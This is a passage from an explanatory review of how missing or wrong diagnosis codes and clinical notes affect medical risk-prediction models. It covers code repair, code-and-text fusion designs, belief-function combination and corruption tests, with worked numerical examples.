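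Drugs and laboratory results can also reveal a missing diagnosis. In 2018, *Combining information from a clinical data warehouse and a pharmaceutical database* described a program that suggested missing diagnoses for more than half of hospital stays. After expert review, the suggestions improved the billing codes by 6 to 8%. Combining prescriptions with test results raised the detection of high potassium by 67%. Drugs with many uses helped little, because they don't point to a particular disease.

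*Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data* (2025) found that a program that reads clinical notes was consistently more sensitive than the codes hospital registrars assigned. The researchers suggest this is partly because notes have become longer and more repetitive, so a relevant condition almost always appears somewhere in them. But clinicians often lengthen notes by copying old text, and a program that finds every mention will also find outdated or mistaken ones.

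Recovered codes can cause label leakage. If a program finds heart failure in a discharge summary and adds the code to the record without a date, a model that predicts events during the stay may train on a diagnosis that clinicians made only at the end. Each recovered code therefore needs a timestamp showing when its evidence entered the record.

### Detecting miscoded patients

A detection program can also look for false codes, which Denoise2Impute never removes. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, Rashidian, Abell-Hart and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 187,187 patients from five US hospitals. The network used laboratory results, drugs, earlier diagnosis codes and other structured data to estimate whether a patient had diabetes. The researchers withheld the current stay's codes from the network, then looked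 for patients whose codes disagreed with its estimates.

Physicians reviewed 64 disagreements between the network and the codes at two of the hospitals, without knowing the result from either. They agreed with the network in 52 cases (81%), including 37 of the 39 in which they were highly confident. From these results, Rashidian and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of patients were missing a diabetes code and 1.9% had one they should not have had.

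The estimates are rough because the physicians reviewed only cases in which the network was confident, and the upper end of the range assumes that the network was right just as often in the others. The physicians also had no clinical notes and did not review patients for whom the codes and the network agreed, so the estimates leave out errors that the two shared.

The network was wrong in 12 of the 64 cases, which is acceptable if a coder checks every case. If the hospital changed the codes automatically, it would introduce about one new error for every four it corrected.

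### Correcting wrong outcome labels

Repairing a patient's inputs doesn't correct wrong outcome labels in the training data. One remedy is to train the model to rely less on any single label. Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, tested this on models that detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They relabeled 10 to 40% of positive training patients as negative and 0.5% of negative ones as positive.

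Their main method, neighbor consistency, penalizes a model when its prediction for a patient differs from its predictions for similar patients. Another method, mix-up, trains the model on blends of two patients. For example, a blend of 70% of a positive patient and 30% of a negative one gets the label 0.7.

When 40% of the positive labels were wrong, neighbor consistency raised the AUROC at the hospital that supplied the training data from 0.856 with ordinary training to 0.884. When 10% were wrong, it made no clear difference (0.885, against 0.890 without it). Combining the two methods gave the best results overall.

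Yang and colleagues chose at random which labels to make wrong. If coders regularly miss the same kind of patient, a patient's neighbors will have the same wrong label, and consistency between them won't help. Replacing the label is better in that case. In *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), models trained on labels from recorded diagnoses found roughly 25% fewer patients whose condition nobody had recorded than models trained on labels based on laboratory results.

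### How a repair can invent disease

A repair program can add more false codes than true ones even if it is wrong about few patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, but only 10 of them have the code for it. The program correctly adds the code for 8 of the other 10. It also wrongly adds the code for 2% of the 980 patients without the disease, or about 20 people, so about 20 of the 28 codes it adds are false.

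With the death rates used earlier, 40% for patients with the disease and 10% for the rest, the AUROC of a model that reads only this code would rise slightly, from 0.516 to 0.527, because eight more real cases now have the code. If a study reported only the AUROC, the repair would look like a success, even though the weight the model learns for the code would fall from 1.76 to about 1.05, since more than half of the coded patients don't have the disease.

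False codes are unlikely to be added to patients' records at random. A program that has learned that obesity and high glucose go with diabetes will add diabetes to the records of people who have both but have not yet developed diabetes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that Denoise2Impute can add noise when a code is very rare or has too few training examples.

Keeping the repaired value as a probability limits the error from a wrong repair. In the invented model for Ruth's risk of death, a heart failure code adds 1.5 to the score. For a patient with none of the three diseases, a false code would raise the predicted risk from 1.8% to 7.6%. Entering a probability of 0.3 instead would add only 0.45 and raise the risk to 2.8%.

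A hospital can also store the estimates separately from the codes that clinicians and coders entered, so that developers who later train models on those records can tell which diagnoses were recorded and which were estimated.

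## Why might combining codes with free text protect a prediction?

A program that repairs diagnosis codes using only the other codes has little information to use when most of them are missing. The case for a multimodal model, which reads both codes and clinical notes, is that notes repeat many of the coded diagnoses, so a note can supply a diagnosis when its code is missing, and that notes contain facts no code records, such as how long a patient has had chest pain.

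Extra facts in the free text can make a model more accurate even when the codes are intact, but losing a code does less harm when the text repeats the same information (redundancy).

### How much notes and codes overlap

In *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between codes and notes in the records of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients. Their software extracted medical concepts from the notes and looked for structured entries with a similar meaning. It found a match for 75% of coded conditions somewhere in the patient's notes, and for 55% in the notes from the same visit. Only 36% of the conditions in the notes had a matching structured entry, and the share fell to 13% across all kinds of concept, including drugs and measurements.

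The 75% may overstate independent repetition, because some of the text came from free-text fields attached to the condition codes. Overlap also depends on the illness. In visits for depression, doctors typically recorded one structured entry, while the notes yielded 15 concepts, and only 5% of the concepts in the notes had a structured match.

Seinen and colleagues could only check the notes for diagnoses that had been coded, which is a bigger problem for the redundancy claim. If a software fault deletes a code after the visit, the notes may well have about a 75% chance of containing the diagnosis. But if the doctor never entered the code, the diagnosis may be missing from the notes for the same reason.

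*Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer* (2026) gives an example of both claims. Among 136 patients with ovarian cancer, 14 had a code for abdominal bloating, 70 had it in their free text, and 71 had it in at least one of the two. The text therefore mentioned bloating for 13 of the 14 patients with a code and for 57 patients without one. For ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, the text mentioned it for only 7 of the 12 patients with a code.

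In the same study, bloating appeared in the text of 18% of the 1,360 patients without cancer. A mention in the text was about 2.8 times as common among patients with cancer as among those without, and a code was about 3.3 times as common. A code was therefore slightly stronger evidence of cancer, but far fewer patients had a code than a mention.

*Text Knows What, Tables Know When* (Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,439 events that a language model had extracted from discharge summaries with structured data from the same hospital stays. The structured data adequately captured 33.5% of the events and had no counterpart for 35.1%. The rest had a counterpart with the wrong time, a different meaning or too little detail. Events found only in the text included the stage of a lung cancer and a statement that a patient had no seizure-like activity. These percentages give trivial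 and important events equal weight, so they don't show how much the text would improve a prediction.

### What a note adds when the code is missing

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Coders enter the disease code for 60 of them (a sensitivity of 0.60) and wrongly enter it for 18 of the other 900 (a specificity of 0.98). Physicians record the disease in their notes for 85 of the 100 (a sensitivity of 0.85) and wrongly record it for 45 of the 900 (a specificity of 0.95).

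Of the 922 patients without a code, 40 have the disease, so a patient with no code has a 4% chance of having it. If errors in the notes are independent of errors in the codes, the notes will mention the disease for 34 (85%) of those 40 patients and for about 44 (5%) of the 882 uncoded patients without it. A mention therefore raises the probability from 4% to 34/78, or 44%.

| Code | Note | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Probability of disease |
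|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Mentions it | 51 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Present | No mention | 9 | 17.1 | 34% |
| Absent | Mentions it | 34 | 44.1 | 44% |
| Absent | No mention | 6 | 837.9 | 0.7% |

Using odds gives the same result. A mention is 17 times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it (0.85/0.05), so it multiplies the odds of disease by 17.

A mention of heart failure in the notes can change a decision. In the invented model for the risk of death, a patient with diabetes, kidney disease and a missing heart failure code has a predicted risk of 12%, below the 20% cutoff for a follow-up visit. With heart failure, the risk would be 38%. If the mention raises the probability of heart failure to 44%, the average of the two risks, weighted by that probability, is 23%, and the patient gets the visit.

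### When the note and the code are wrong together

The main objection is that errors in codes and notes are often correlated. Ben-Miled, Shebesh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Fusion of Routine Care Electronic Health Records (EHR)*, point out that codes come from the notes, so a diagnosis the physician never wrote down will be missing from both.

Suppose the notes mention the disease for only 40% of the 40 patients whose code is missing, or 16 patients, rather than 85%. With the same 44 false mentions, the probability that a patient has the disease if the notes mention it is 16/60, or 27%. The weighted risk for the patient with the missing heart failure code falls to 19%, just below the cutoff.

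Part of this fall occurs because the notes now contain fewer diagnoses overall. If they still mention the disease for 85% of the coded patients, their total sensitivity is 67%. Notes with that sensitivity, but with errors independent of those in the codes, would give a probability of 38%. The rest of the fall, from 38% to 27%, occurs because the notes miss the disease in the same patients as the codes.

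A false diagnosis can also pass from a note to a code. If all 18 false codes came from false statements in the notes, the probability of disease when both sources agree would be 74% instead of 98%. Ruth's record has both kinds of shared error. Her false pneumonia code came from her physician's note, and her notes didn't mention any of the three diseases missing from her codes, so reading the notes would not have helped.

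The 40% is invented, and the real figure probably varies by disease. Searle and colleagues found that coders sometimes left out high blood pressure even when the physician had listed it, so a note can help there. Physicians may leave high potassium out of the note, so the test result is a better substitute for the code than the note is.

The next table shows how shared errors affect robustness. It gives the AUROC for identifying patients who have the disease when coders enter 60% of the true codes and when they enter only 30%. In the last row, the notes mention the disease for 85% of affected patients with a code and 40% of affected patients without one.

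| Information used | 60% of true codes entered | 30% of true codes entered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Code and note, independent errors | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Code and note, shared omissions | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The notes prevent most of the damage when errors in the codes and notes are independent, but only about a third of it when both omit the same information. A test that deletes codes at random, regardless of what the notes contain, is therefore likely to make text look more protective than it would be against real omissions.

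### Copied text

An error can also spread from one note to another, because clinicians paste old text into new notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) report in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* that copied text in one intensive care unit grew from 42% of resident physicians' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. They compared the copied text in 173 notes with orders, drug records and reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Of the 521 errors, 61% were omissions, such as an antibiotic that was on the drug record but not in the physician's plan. A single reviewer judged the notes, which all came from one hospital.

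A model can become far too confident if it counts a copied diagnosis as new evidence. If two notes independently mention the disease, each mention multiplies the odds by 17, and together they raise the probability for a patient without a code from 4% to 93%. If the second mention is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 44%, the level after one mention. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that systems that read notes should give less weight to heavily duplicated ones or decline to predict from them.

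A system can also learn from data how much weight to give each source. Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, built one that estimates whether a patient has a symptom such as breathlessness. One part makes an estimate from the structured data, and another estimates from the note whether the symptom is present. In their worked example, the structured data give a probability of 30% and the uncertain evidence gives 80%. Combining them as independent evidence gives

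(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Rabaey and colleagues then added a component that learns how to weigh the two estimates, which improved calibration, especially when the note left out a symptom. They tested the system on 10,000 simulated patients, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle the mistakes of real coders and physicians.

### Three places to combine the inputs

The effect of a missing or wrong note also depends on how a model combines its inputs. *Multimodal data for predictive medicine* (Boie, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of fusion.

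In early fusion, developers turn the text into columns, such as one for each disease, with a 1 if the notes mention it, and place them beside the columns for codes. A single model takes the combined row as input. If a patient has no notes, the text columns still need values. Filling them with zeros makes that patient look like one whose notes mention no diseases.

In intermediate fusion, one neural network turns the codes into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. A shared network combines the two lists, and developers can train all the parts together. This lets the model learn from combinations, such as a borderline laboratory result that matters only when the note describes worsening breathlessness. But it also means an absent note can disrupt how the shared network handles the codes. Boie and colleagues consider this the most powerful of the three designs, but it needs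 more data and computing power, and developers have to plan for missing inputs.

In late fusion, a separate model makes a prediction from each input, and a final step combines the predictions. Suppose the code model estimates a risk of 12%, the text model estimates 40%, and the final step averages them to 26%. If the note is missing, the hospital can use the 12% alone. Boie and colleagues therefore recommend late fusion for early use in hospitals, where notes often arrive after other data. The weakness of late fusion is that neither model can use the other's input to interpret its own.

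None of the three fusion methods automatically detects a false note. In the late fusion example, a note about the wrong patient might lead the text model to estimate 2%, lowering the average to 7%. Early and intermediate fusion can learn to discount a statement that conflicts with the codes or laboratory results, but only if the training records contain enough similar conflicts. *CRS-Triage* (2026) makes the related criticism that most existing methods deal with absent inputs rather than with two inputs that are present but differ in reliability.

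### M-BEHRT: visit data and medical reports

*Multimodal BEHRT* (2025) describes M-BEHRT, a model that predicts whether patients treated for breast cancer will be alive and free of disease three years after surgery. The researchers trained it on records from the Institut Curie in Paris, covering up to one year after surgery.

One branch of M-BEHRT reads each patient's visits as a sequence of structured entries, such as the department, treatment, tumor size and blood results. Each entry is labeled with what it measures, so this branch can skip missing values. The other branch reads the free-text reports in order. The researchers trained the branches separately, froze them, and then trained a small network called a cross-attention module to combine their outputs. This resembles late fusion, but with a learned combination instead of a simple average.

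On 520 test patients, the visit branch and the text branch each had an AUROC of 0.75. Together they reached 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a standard score based on tumor size, tumor grade and affected lymph nodes. The researchers call the gain from combining the branches slight. It is also uncertain, because only about 32 of the test patients had relapsed or died, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined model runs from 0.70 to 0.84.

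Combining codes with free text could make a prediction much more robust even if it makes it only slightly more accurate. If a model does equally well with either input alone and only slightly better with both, the two may contain much of the same information, so one could replace the other. *ICYM2I* (2025) divides the information in two inputs into what is unique to each, what they share, and what appears only when they are combined. Shared information adds no accuracy when both inputs are intact, but it is still available when one is lost.

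The M-BEHRT results don't establish whether combining codes with free text protects a prediction. The two scores of 0.75 come from branches used alone, so they don't show how the combined model would perform if a patient's reports were missing or false.

### Belief functions: leaving room for "don't know"

Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*, used a different way to combine structured data and notes from the MIMIC-III intensive-care dataset. For each input, their model divides one unit of belief among "dies", "survives" and "don't know". It then combines the two sets of beliefs using Dempster's rule, which works as follows:

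1. Multiply each belief from the structured data by each belief from the notes.
2. Assign each product to the outcome that fits both. "Dies" with "don't know" counts as "dies".
3. Discard the products that conflict, such as "dies" with "survives", and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Split what remains of "don't know" equally between the two outcomes.

Here is an invented patient whose structured data and notes disagree.

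| | Dies | Survives | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Notes | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Combined, after step 3 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The final risk of death is 60%. If the notes were missing and the system assigned all of the notes' belief to "don't know", the structured data alone would determine the risk, which would be 35%. The design can therefore handle a missing note. A false note is harder to handle because it can produce a strong belief in the wrong outcome, and step 3 removes the evidence of conflict.

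Dempster's rule also assumes the two inputs are independent evidence. In the example, the notes alone give a risk estimate of 75%. Combining the notes with an exact copy would raise the estimate to 87%, although the copy contains nothing new. Training on real outcomes may reduce this error, since the model can learn to assign weaker beliefs if strong ones lead to bad predictions.

Ruan and colleagues tested the model on patients from a dataset of about 38,000, of whom 11.8% died in hospital. They used notes from the first 24 hours.

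| Model for predicting death | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.724 | 0.293 |
| Structured data only | 0.843 | 0.458 |
| Both, joined in one list | 0.840 | 0.469 |
| Both, combined with belief functions | 0.853 | 0.498 |

Simply joining the inputs didn't improve the AUROC over structured data alone, but it raised the AUPRC slightly. The belief-function model raised both. At the cutoffs the researchers used, it flagged fewer survivors than the model that used only structured data, but it also identified fewer of the deaths (74% compared with 78%).

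Ruan and colleagues also report more reliable probabilities, based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Their best version scored 0.118, compared with 0.161 for the best competing model (lower is better). However, giving every patient the same 11.8% risk would score about 0.104, which is better than either. This is probably because training gave each death about 7.5 times the weight of each survival, which inflates predicted risks. Despite the improvement over the competing model, the probabilities still need recalibration.

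The researchers did not report a test on deliberately damaged records, so the model's robustness remains unknown.

### Accuracy without robustness

A multimodal model can be accurate and still depend almost entirely on one input. Suppose the heart failure code and a mention of heart failure in the notes always appear together in the training records. The invented model for the risk of death gives heart failure a weight of 1.5, and any split of that weight between the code and the note would give the same predictions for those records. The table shows the predicted risk for a patient with all three diseases under three such splits.

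| Weight on code | Weight on note | Both present | Code missing | Note missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 38% | 12% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 38% | 22% | 22% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 38% | 38% | 12% |

The three models have the same AUROC and calibration on complete records, so an ordinary test can't distinguish between them. However, only the model with equal weights keeps the patient above the 20% cutoff whichever input is missing.

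Neural networks often weight their inputs unevenly. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) calls this "modality laziness" and describes one cause. Networks learn faster from some inputs than from others, and once the easier input explains the training outcomes, little error remains to drive learning from the harder one. Clinical notes could become the easier input if they state a diagnosis outright while structured data spreads the same information over many laboratory results and drugs.

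*UniMod* (2026) describes a model that diagnoses patients from medical images and text, but learned to fit the diagnoses almost entirely from the text. During training, the error of the combined model fell to 0.026, while the error of its image branch stayed at 0.774. On one dataset, the text branch had an AUROC of 0.91 and the image branch only 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed either input.

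Their alternative, also called UniMod, trains each branch to be useful alone. It reduced the gap between the branches from 0.58 to 0.06, had the highest overall performance, and lost much less performance when an input was missing. The experiment used images rather than diagnosis codes, but the weights in a model of codes and notes can become uneven in the same way. Modality dropout, which hides one input at random during training, can also move a model toward the middle row of the table.

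## Does free text protect a prediction when the structured data are damaged?

Testing this requires damaging the structured data, leaving the free text intact, and comparing a model that uses the text with one that doesn't. The closest match to this experiment is *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (Ruan and colleagues, August 2025), which used two very different datasets. Ruan's team shares several members with the group that built the belief-function model.

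| | MIMIC-III, Boston | Singapore General Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 38,468 in intensive care | 71,082 having surgery |
| Outcomes to predict | Death; days in intensive care | Hours of surgery |
| Structured fields | 38 | 70 |
| Free text | Two kinds of nursing note, physician notes, radiology reports | Radiology results, heart test results, proposed operation, diagnosis before surgery |
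| Share of text missing | About 65% | About 15% |

The Boston fields include personal details, treatments, the first vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours, and long-term diseases such as diabetes and heart failure. The notes come from the same 24 hours, and the researchers kept only the longest note of each kind.

### Every field becomes a sentence

The model turns the structured data into text, so that one network can handle both modalities:

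1. A template turns each field into a sentence. A 1 for smoking becomes "The patient has smoking history." If a note is missing, the model receives the sentence "There is no data available."
2. SimCSE, a language model, converts each sentence or note into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers froze SimCSE, so its own weights didn't change during training.
3. A transformer, a neural network that learns which of its inputs bear on one another, combines all the lists into a single one that represents the patient.
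4. A small network turns that list into a prediction.

The templates don't distinguish a missing code from the absence of a disease. A 0 for diabetes becomes "The patient does not have diabetes mellitus", so the wrong zero in Ruth's row would become a false statement that she doesn't have diabetes. If her notes mentioned diabetes, the transformer's prediction would depend on how it weighted the two conflicting statements.

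### Results on undamaged records

The table compares the model with and without text, and includes three of the eight other models it was tested against. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and FT-Transformer is a neural network for tables. TransTab also uses the notes, but it learns word meanings from the hospital's own records instead of starting from a trained language model. The last two columns give the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Lower is better, and large errors count heavily because they are squared.

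| Model | Reads free text | AUROC, death | RMSE, days in intensive care | RMSE, hours of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.846 | 5.731 | 1.364 |
| FT-Transformer | No | 0.848 | 5.722 | 1.343 |
| Ruan and colleagues, without text | No | 0.844 | 5.755 | 1.340 |
| TransTab | Yes | 0.827 | 5.801 | 1.349 |
| Ruan and colleagues, full model | Yes | 0.855 | 5.692 | 1.197 |

Text improved all three predictions by very different amounts. It raised the AUROC for death by only 0.011 but cut the error in the surgery prediction by 10.7%, or almost nine minutes.

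For predicting death, the sentences mattered more than the notes. SimCSE's AUROC fell to 0.822 when it received raw values instead of sentences but kept the notes, compared with 0.844 when it received sentences without notes. For surgery, the text mattered more than the sentences. The error rose to 1.263 hours without the sentences and to 1.340 hours without the text.

### Results on damaged records

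Ruan and colleagues then corrupted 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the structured data and left the text unchanged. They replaced randomly chosen entries with values drawn at random from other patients, a procedure that *SCARF* (2021) introduced for training neural networks.

Ruan and colleagues' full model did better than all eight rivals at every corruption rate, and its performance generally worsened more slowly. The version without text declined much as the rivals did. Comparing these two versions is the most informative part of the experiment because they differ only in the text, while seven of the eight rivals read no text and also differ from the full model in other ways. The gap between the two versions widened as the structured data got worse, as expected if text protects a prediction.

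The researchers report these results in curves and words, without a table of scores, so the evidence is firmer on the direction of the effect than on its size. They also don't say whether they corrupted the training records, the test records or both. If they corrupted both, the notes might protect the model less against a fault that appears only after training.

The gap between the models with and without text must eventually widen as more structured values are corrupted. If every structured value were random, a model without text could only guess, with an AUROC of 0.5, but a model with text that was trained on such records could still use the notes. In the belief-function study, which used almost the same patients, Ruan and colleagues found that notes alone predicted death with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72, depending on the language model. The gap would therefore grow from 0.011 on intact records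 to roughly 0.2 on completely random ones. Much of that growth could come at corruption rates far above 20%, because the undamaged fields can make up for a few bad ones.

TransTab's results give some independent support to the idea that free text protects predictions. It was the weakest of the five models in the table at predicting death, yet Ruan and colleagues report that it resisted corruption better than the other rivals, especially at high corruption rates. Having less performance to lose explains little of this resistance, because TransTab's advantage over guessing was 0.327, only 6% smaller than FT-Transformer's 0.348. However, the researchers didn't test TransTab without text, so some other feature of its design could be responsible.

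### Why was the effect larger in Singapore?

The models' curves differed more in the Singapore data than in MIMIC-III. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this is because far less of the Singapore text was missing. In the later journal version of the belief-function study, Ruan and colleagues also found that notes improved predictions more in an added dataset, ZICIP, than in MIMIC-III. They attribute this to better notes with fewer gaps, although they were comparing results on undamaged data.

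The content of the text may matter at least as much. One of the four text fields in the Singapore data is the proposed operation, which strongly predicts how long surgery will take. The structured data include the surgical specialty, but orthopedics covers operations on both fingers and hips. No note in the Boston data has such a direct link to death, the outcome predicted there. The two datasets also differ in their patients and outcomes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of missing text. Comparing patients with and without notes in the same dataset would be a better test if the two groups were equally ill.

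Text that names the operation might have made the model more accurate without making it more robust. If the text and the structured data held unrelated facts and the model added up their effects, corrupting the structured data would increase the squared error by the same amount with or without text. An increase of 0.5, for example, would raise the error from 1.197 to 1.39 hours with text and from 1.340 to 1.52 hours without it, narrowing the gap from 0.14 to 0.13. But Ruan and colleagues report that the full model's error rose more slowly, which suggests that the text was replacing some of the damaged information. This is plausible because if corruption changes the specialty from orthopedics to eye surgery, "total knee replacement" in the text still identifies the type of operation.

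### How realistic was the damage?

Corrupting 20% of diagnosis values changes fewer than 20% of them, because a random draw often returns the original value. Of the 38,468 Boston patients, 10,127 (26%) had heart failure. At the 20% rate, the procedure would select about 2,025 of them and assign heart failure again to 26% of those. About 1,490 patients, or 15% of those with heart failure, would lose the diagnosis, and about the same number of patients without heart failure would gain it.

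A 15% loss is close to the 16% of high blood pressure codes that Searle and colleagues found potentially missing in MIMIC-III, but far below the 80% loss implied by the mean sensitivity Guo and colleagues found for conditions defined by laboratory tests. The mix of errors is also unrealistic, because this procedure invents as many diagnoses as it deletes, while the real errors in those conditions were mostly omissions.

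Most of the damage didn't affect diagnoses. The published description of the Boston patients lists six diagnoses: high blood pressure, diabetes, alcohol abuse, stroke, heart failure and ischemic heart disease. If those are the only ones among the 38 structured fields, replacing 20% of the fields changes between seven and eight per patient, and only about one of those is a diagnosis. The rest are mainly laboratory values, treatments and personal details. The experiment therefore tests damage to structured data in general and provides little evidence about missing diagnosis codes.

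The faults were also unrelated to the notes. Ruan and colleagues had in mind errors that staff introduce while copying structured data between record systems. Assuming that the notes are intact is reasonable for those errors, but poor for a diagnosis that the physician never wrote down. *P-Transformer* (Ruan, Lan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the same scores and corruption test, so it is not a replication. It justifies the design by stating that free text is less susceptible to entry errors, but the disagreements that Kwon and colleagues found between notes and tables give reason to doubt that notes are always the safer source.

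For the Boston data, the researchers limited vital signs, laboratory results and notes to the first 24 hours, but they state no such limit for diagnoses and don't say where they got them. In MIMIC-III, the obvious source is the ICD codes that coders assign after discharge. If the researchers used those, label leakage would make the notes look less valuable than they would be on a ward.

Finally, SimCSE is a language model from 2021 that reads at most 512 tokens, or pieces of words, so it cut off the ends of long notes. A current language model could read every note in full and might recover more of the information lost from the structured data.

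### A test with four kinds of input

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues ran a related test in October 2026, reported in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*. They predicted death within 48 hours from structured data, time series of vital signs and other measurements, chest X-rays, and text. They used 45,036 observations of 6,486 patients from HAIM-MIMIC-MM, a version of MIMIC, and 2.7% of the observations preceded a death.

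The models were trained on undamaged data, then tested on records with one of the four modalities damaged at a time. At the mildest level, 10% of that modality's numbers were set to zero and a little random noise was added to the rest. At the most severe level, 50% were set to zero and much more noise was added to the rest.

Averaged over all four modalities and three levels of damage, the AUROC of the paper's own model fell from 0.869 to 0.856. The AUROC of Flex-MoE, one of the mixture-of-experts models in MuteBench, fell slightly less, from 0.869 to 0.859. Damage to the structured data or the measurement series did substantially more harm than similar damage to the X-rays or the text, so the intact text and images did not fully make up for bad structured data. One reason may be that the text was a weak predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.747 for the structured data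 and 0.793 for the measurement series.

Palo and colleagues had designed their model to discount unreliable inputs. For each modality, the model produces a value μ, a precision τ that expresses how certain that value is, and a reliability *r* between 0 and 1. It combines two modalities as follows:

combined value = (*r*<sub>1</sub>τ<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>τ<sub>2</sub>μ<sub>2</sub>) / (1 + *r*<sub>1</sub>τ<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>τ<sub>2</sub>)

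Suppose damaged structured data give a value of 2 with a weight (*r*τ) of 3, and intact notes give a value of 0 with a weight of 1. The combined value is 6/5, or 1.2. If the model detected the damage and cut the weight on the structured data to 0.3, the combined value would fall to 0.26, close to the value of 0 from the notes alone.

In the experiment, the average weight the model gave the structured data fell by only about 5% under the most severe damage, which in this example would lower the combined value from 1.20 to about 1.18. The model had not been trained to recognize damaged data. Intact notes can't correct a prediction if the model still gives the damaged fields almost as much weight as before.

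In a second dataset from the same study, Palo and colleagues used X-rays, heart tracings and laboratory results to detect an enlarged heart. When they replaced every laboratory value with a random number, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.769. The model had lowered the reliability it assigned to the laboratory results from 0.37 to 0.11, but it may have withstood the damage simply because its predictions depended little on those results, which were the weakest of the three inputs, with an AUROC of 0.62 alone.

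Neither test shows whether text protects a prediction, because Palo and colleagues didn't compare models with and without text on the damaged data. They also damaged lists of numbers that other software had computed from the records, and setting half of such a list to zero is different from losing half of a patient's diagnoses.

Tests like these could miss part of the harm, depending on which measures they use. *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection* describes a model that uses heart tracings and nine structured features. Blanking all nine features lowered its AUROC only from 0.845 to 0.839, but lowered its AUPRC from 0.489 to 0.432. For predictions of death, Ruan and colleagues reported AUROC and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), so their results don't show how corruption affected AUPRC or calibration.

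### How much can notes add?

Notes can serve as a backup only if they contain enough information about the outcome, and recent studies disagree on how much they contain.

In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of death among patients with heart failure, late fusion of text and structured data ranked patients significantly better than the best model that used only one of them. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) reports a smaller gain for death in intensive care, where adding notes with the best text encoder raised the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.875 and the AUPRC from 0.456 to 0.460. When the researchers added X-rays as well, the model did worse than with structured data alone. In *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026), a model that received only notes from MIMIC-III had a higher F1 score (a combination of precision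 and recall) than one that received only measurements, 0.528 against 0.496.

The clearest negative result comes from Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*. They predicted death within 30 days for 65,366 patients in MIMIC-IV, using only what was in the record six hours after admission to intensive care. The structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.897, and adding text did not reliably improve the predictions. The largest gain in AUPRC consistent with their results was 0.0068, about the size of the random variation between training runs.

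The only usable notes in that study were radiology reports, and just 19.6% of patients had one in time. The other four-fifths had no text for a model to use if their structured data were wrong. Ismukhamedova and colleagues didn't damage any records, so their study doesn't contradict the Singapore result, but it shows that a hospital can't rely on text for predictions in the first few hours.

### Damage to diagnosis codes alone

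No published experiment appears to damage only the diagnosis codes, leave the notes intact, and compare models with and without the notes. Han and colleagues isolated the effect of missing codes, but only in models that used no text. Ruan and colleagues included text in their model but damaged every kind of structured field.

Part of the reason may be that MIMIC-IV lacks the nursing and physician notes that Ruan and colleagues used from MIMIC-III. Discharge summaries are a risky substitute in a model that predicts death during a stay. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found 1,211 intensive-care stays in which the summary carried a time within the first six hours, but staff had filed 98.6% of those summaries later. About 35% of these patients died, compared with 12% overall, so the presence of a summary alone would have given the model information about the outcome that was not available at the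 time of prediction.

A hospital with early notes and two sources of codes could run the missing experiment. It would combine the codes from both sources to train two models, one with the notes and one without, then test both models using codes from only one source. The missing codes would be real omissions, concentrated in the diseases and patients that source tends to miss, and the notes would include or omit those diagnoses as they do in practice.

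## What happens when the free text is missing or wrong?

The main experiments on damaged structured data left the free text intact. In a hospital, a note may not exist yet when the model makes its prediction, or it may contain a mistake that affects the prediction more than a correct code does.

### What the network receives when there is no note

A multimodal network still needs an input when a note is missing. The simplest is a list of zeros, called a blank vector, but this can shift the prediction. If notes add 0.6 to the average patient's score, a blank vector leaves the score 0.6 lower than an average note would. That would turn a predicted risk of 20% into 12%. The network can learn to compensate, but only if some training patients also have blank vectors.

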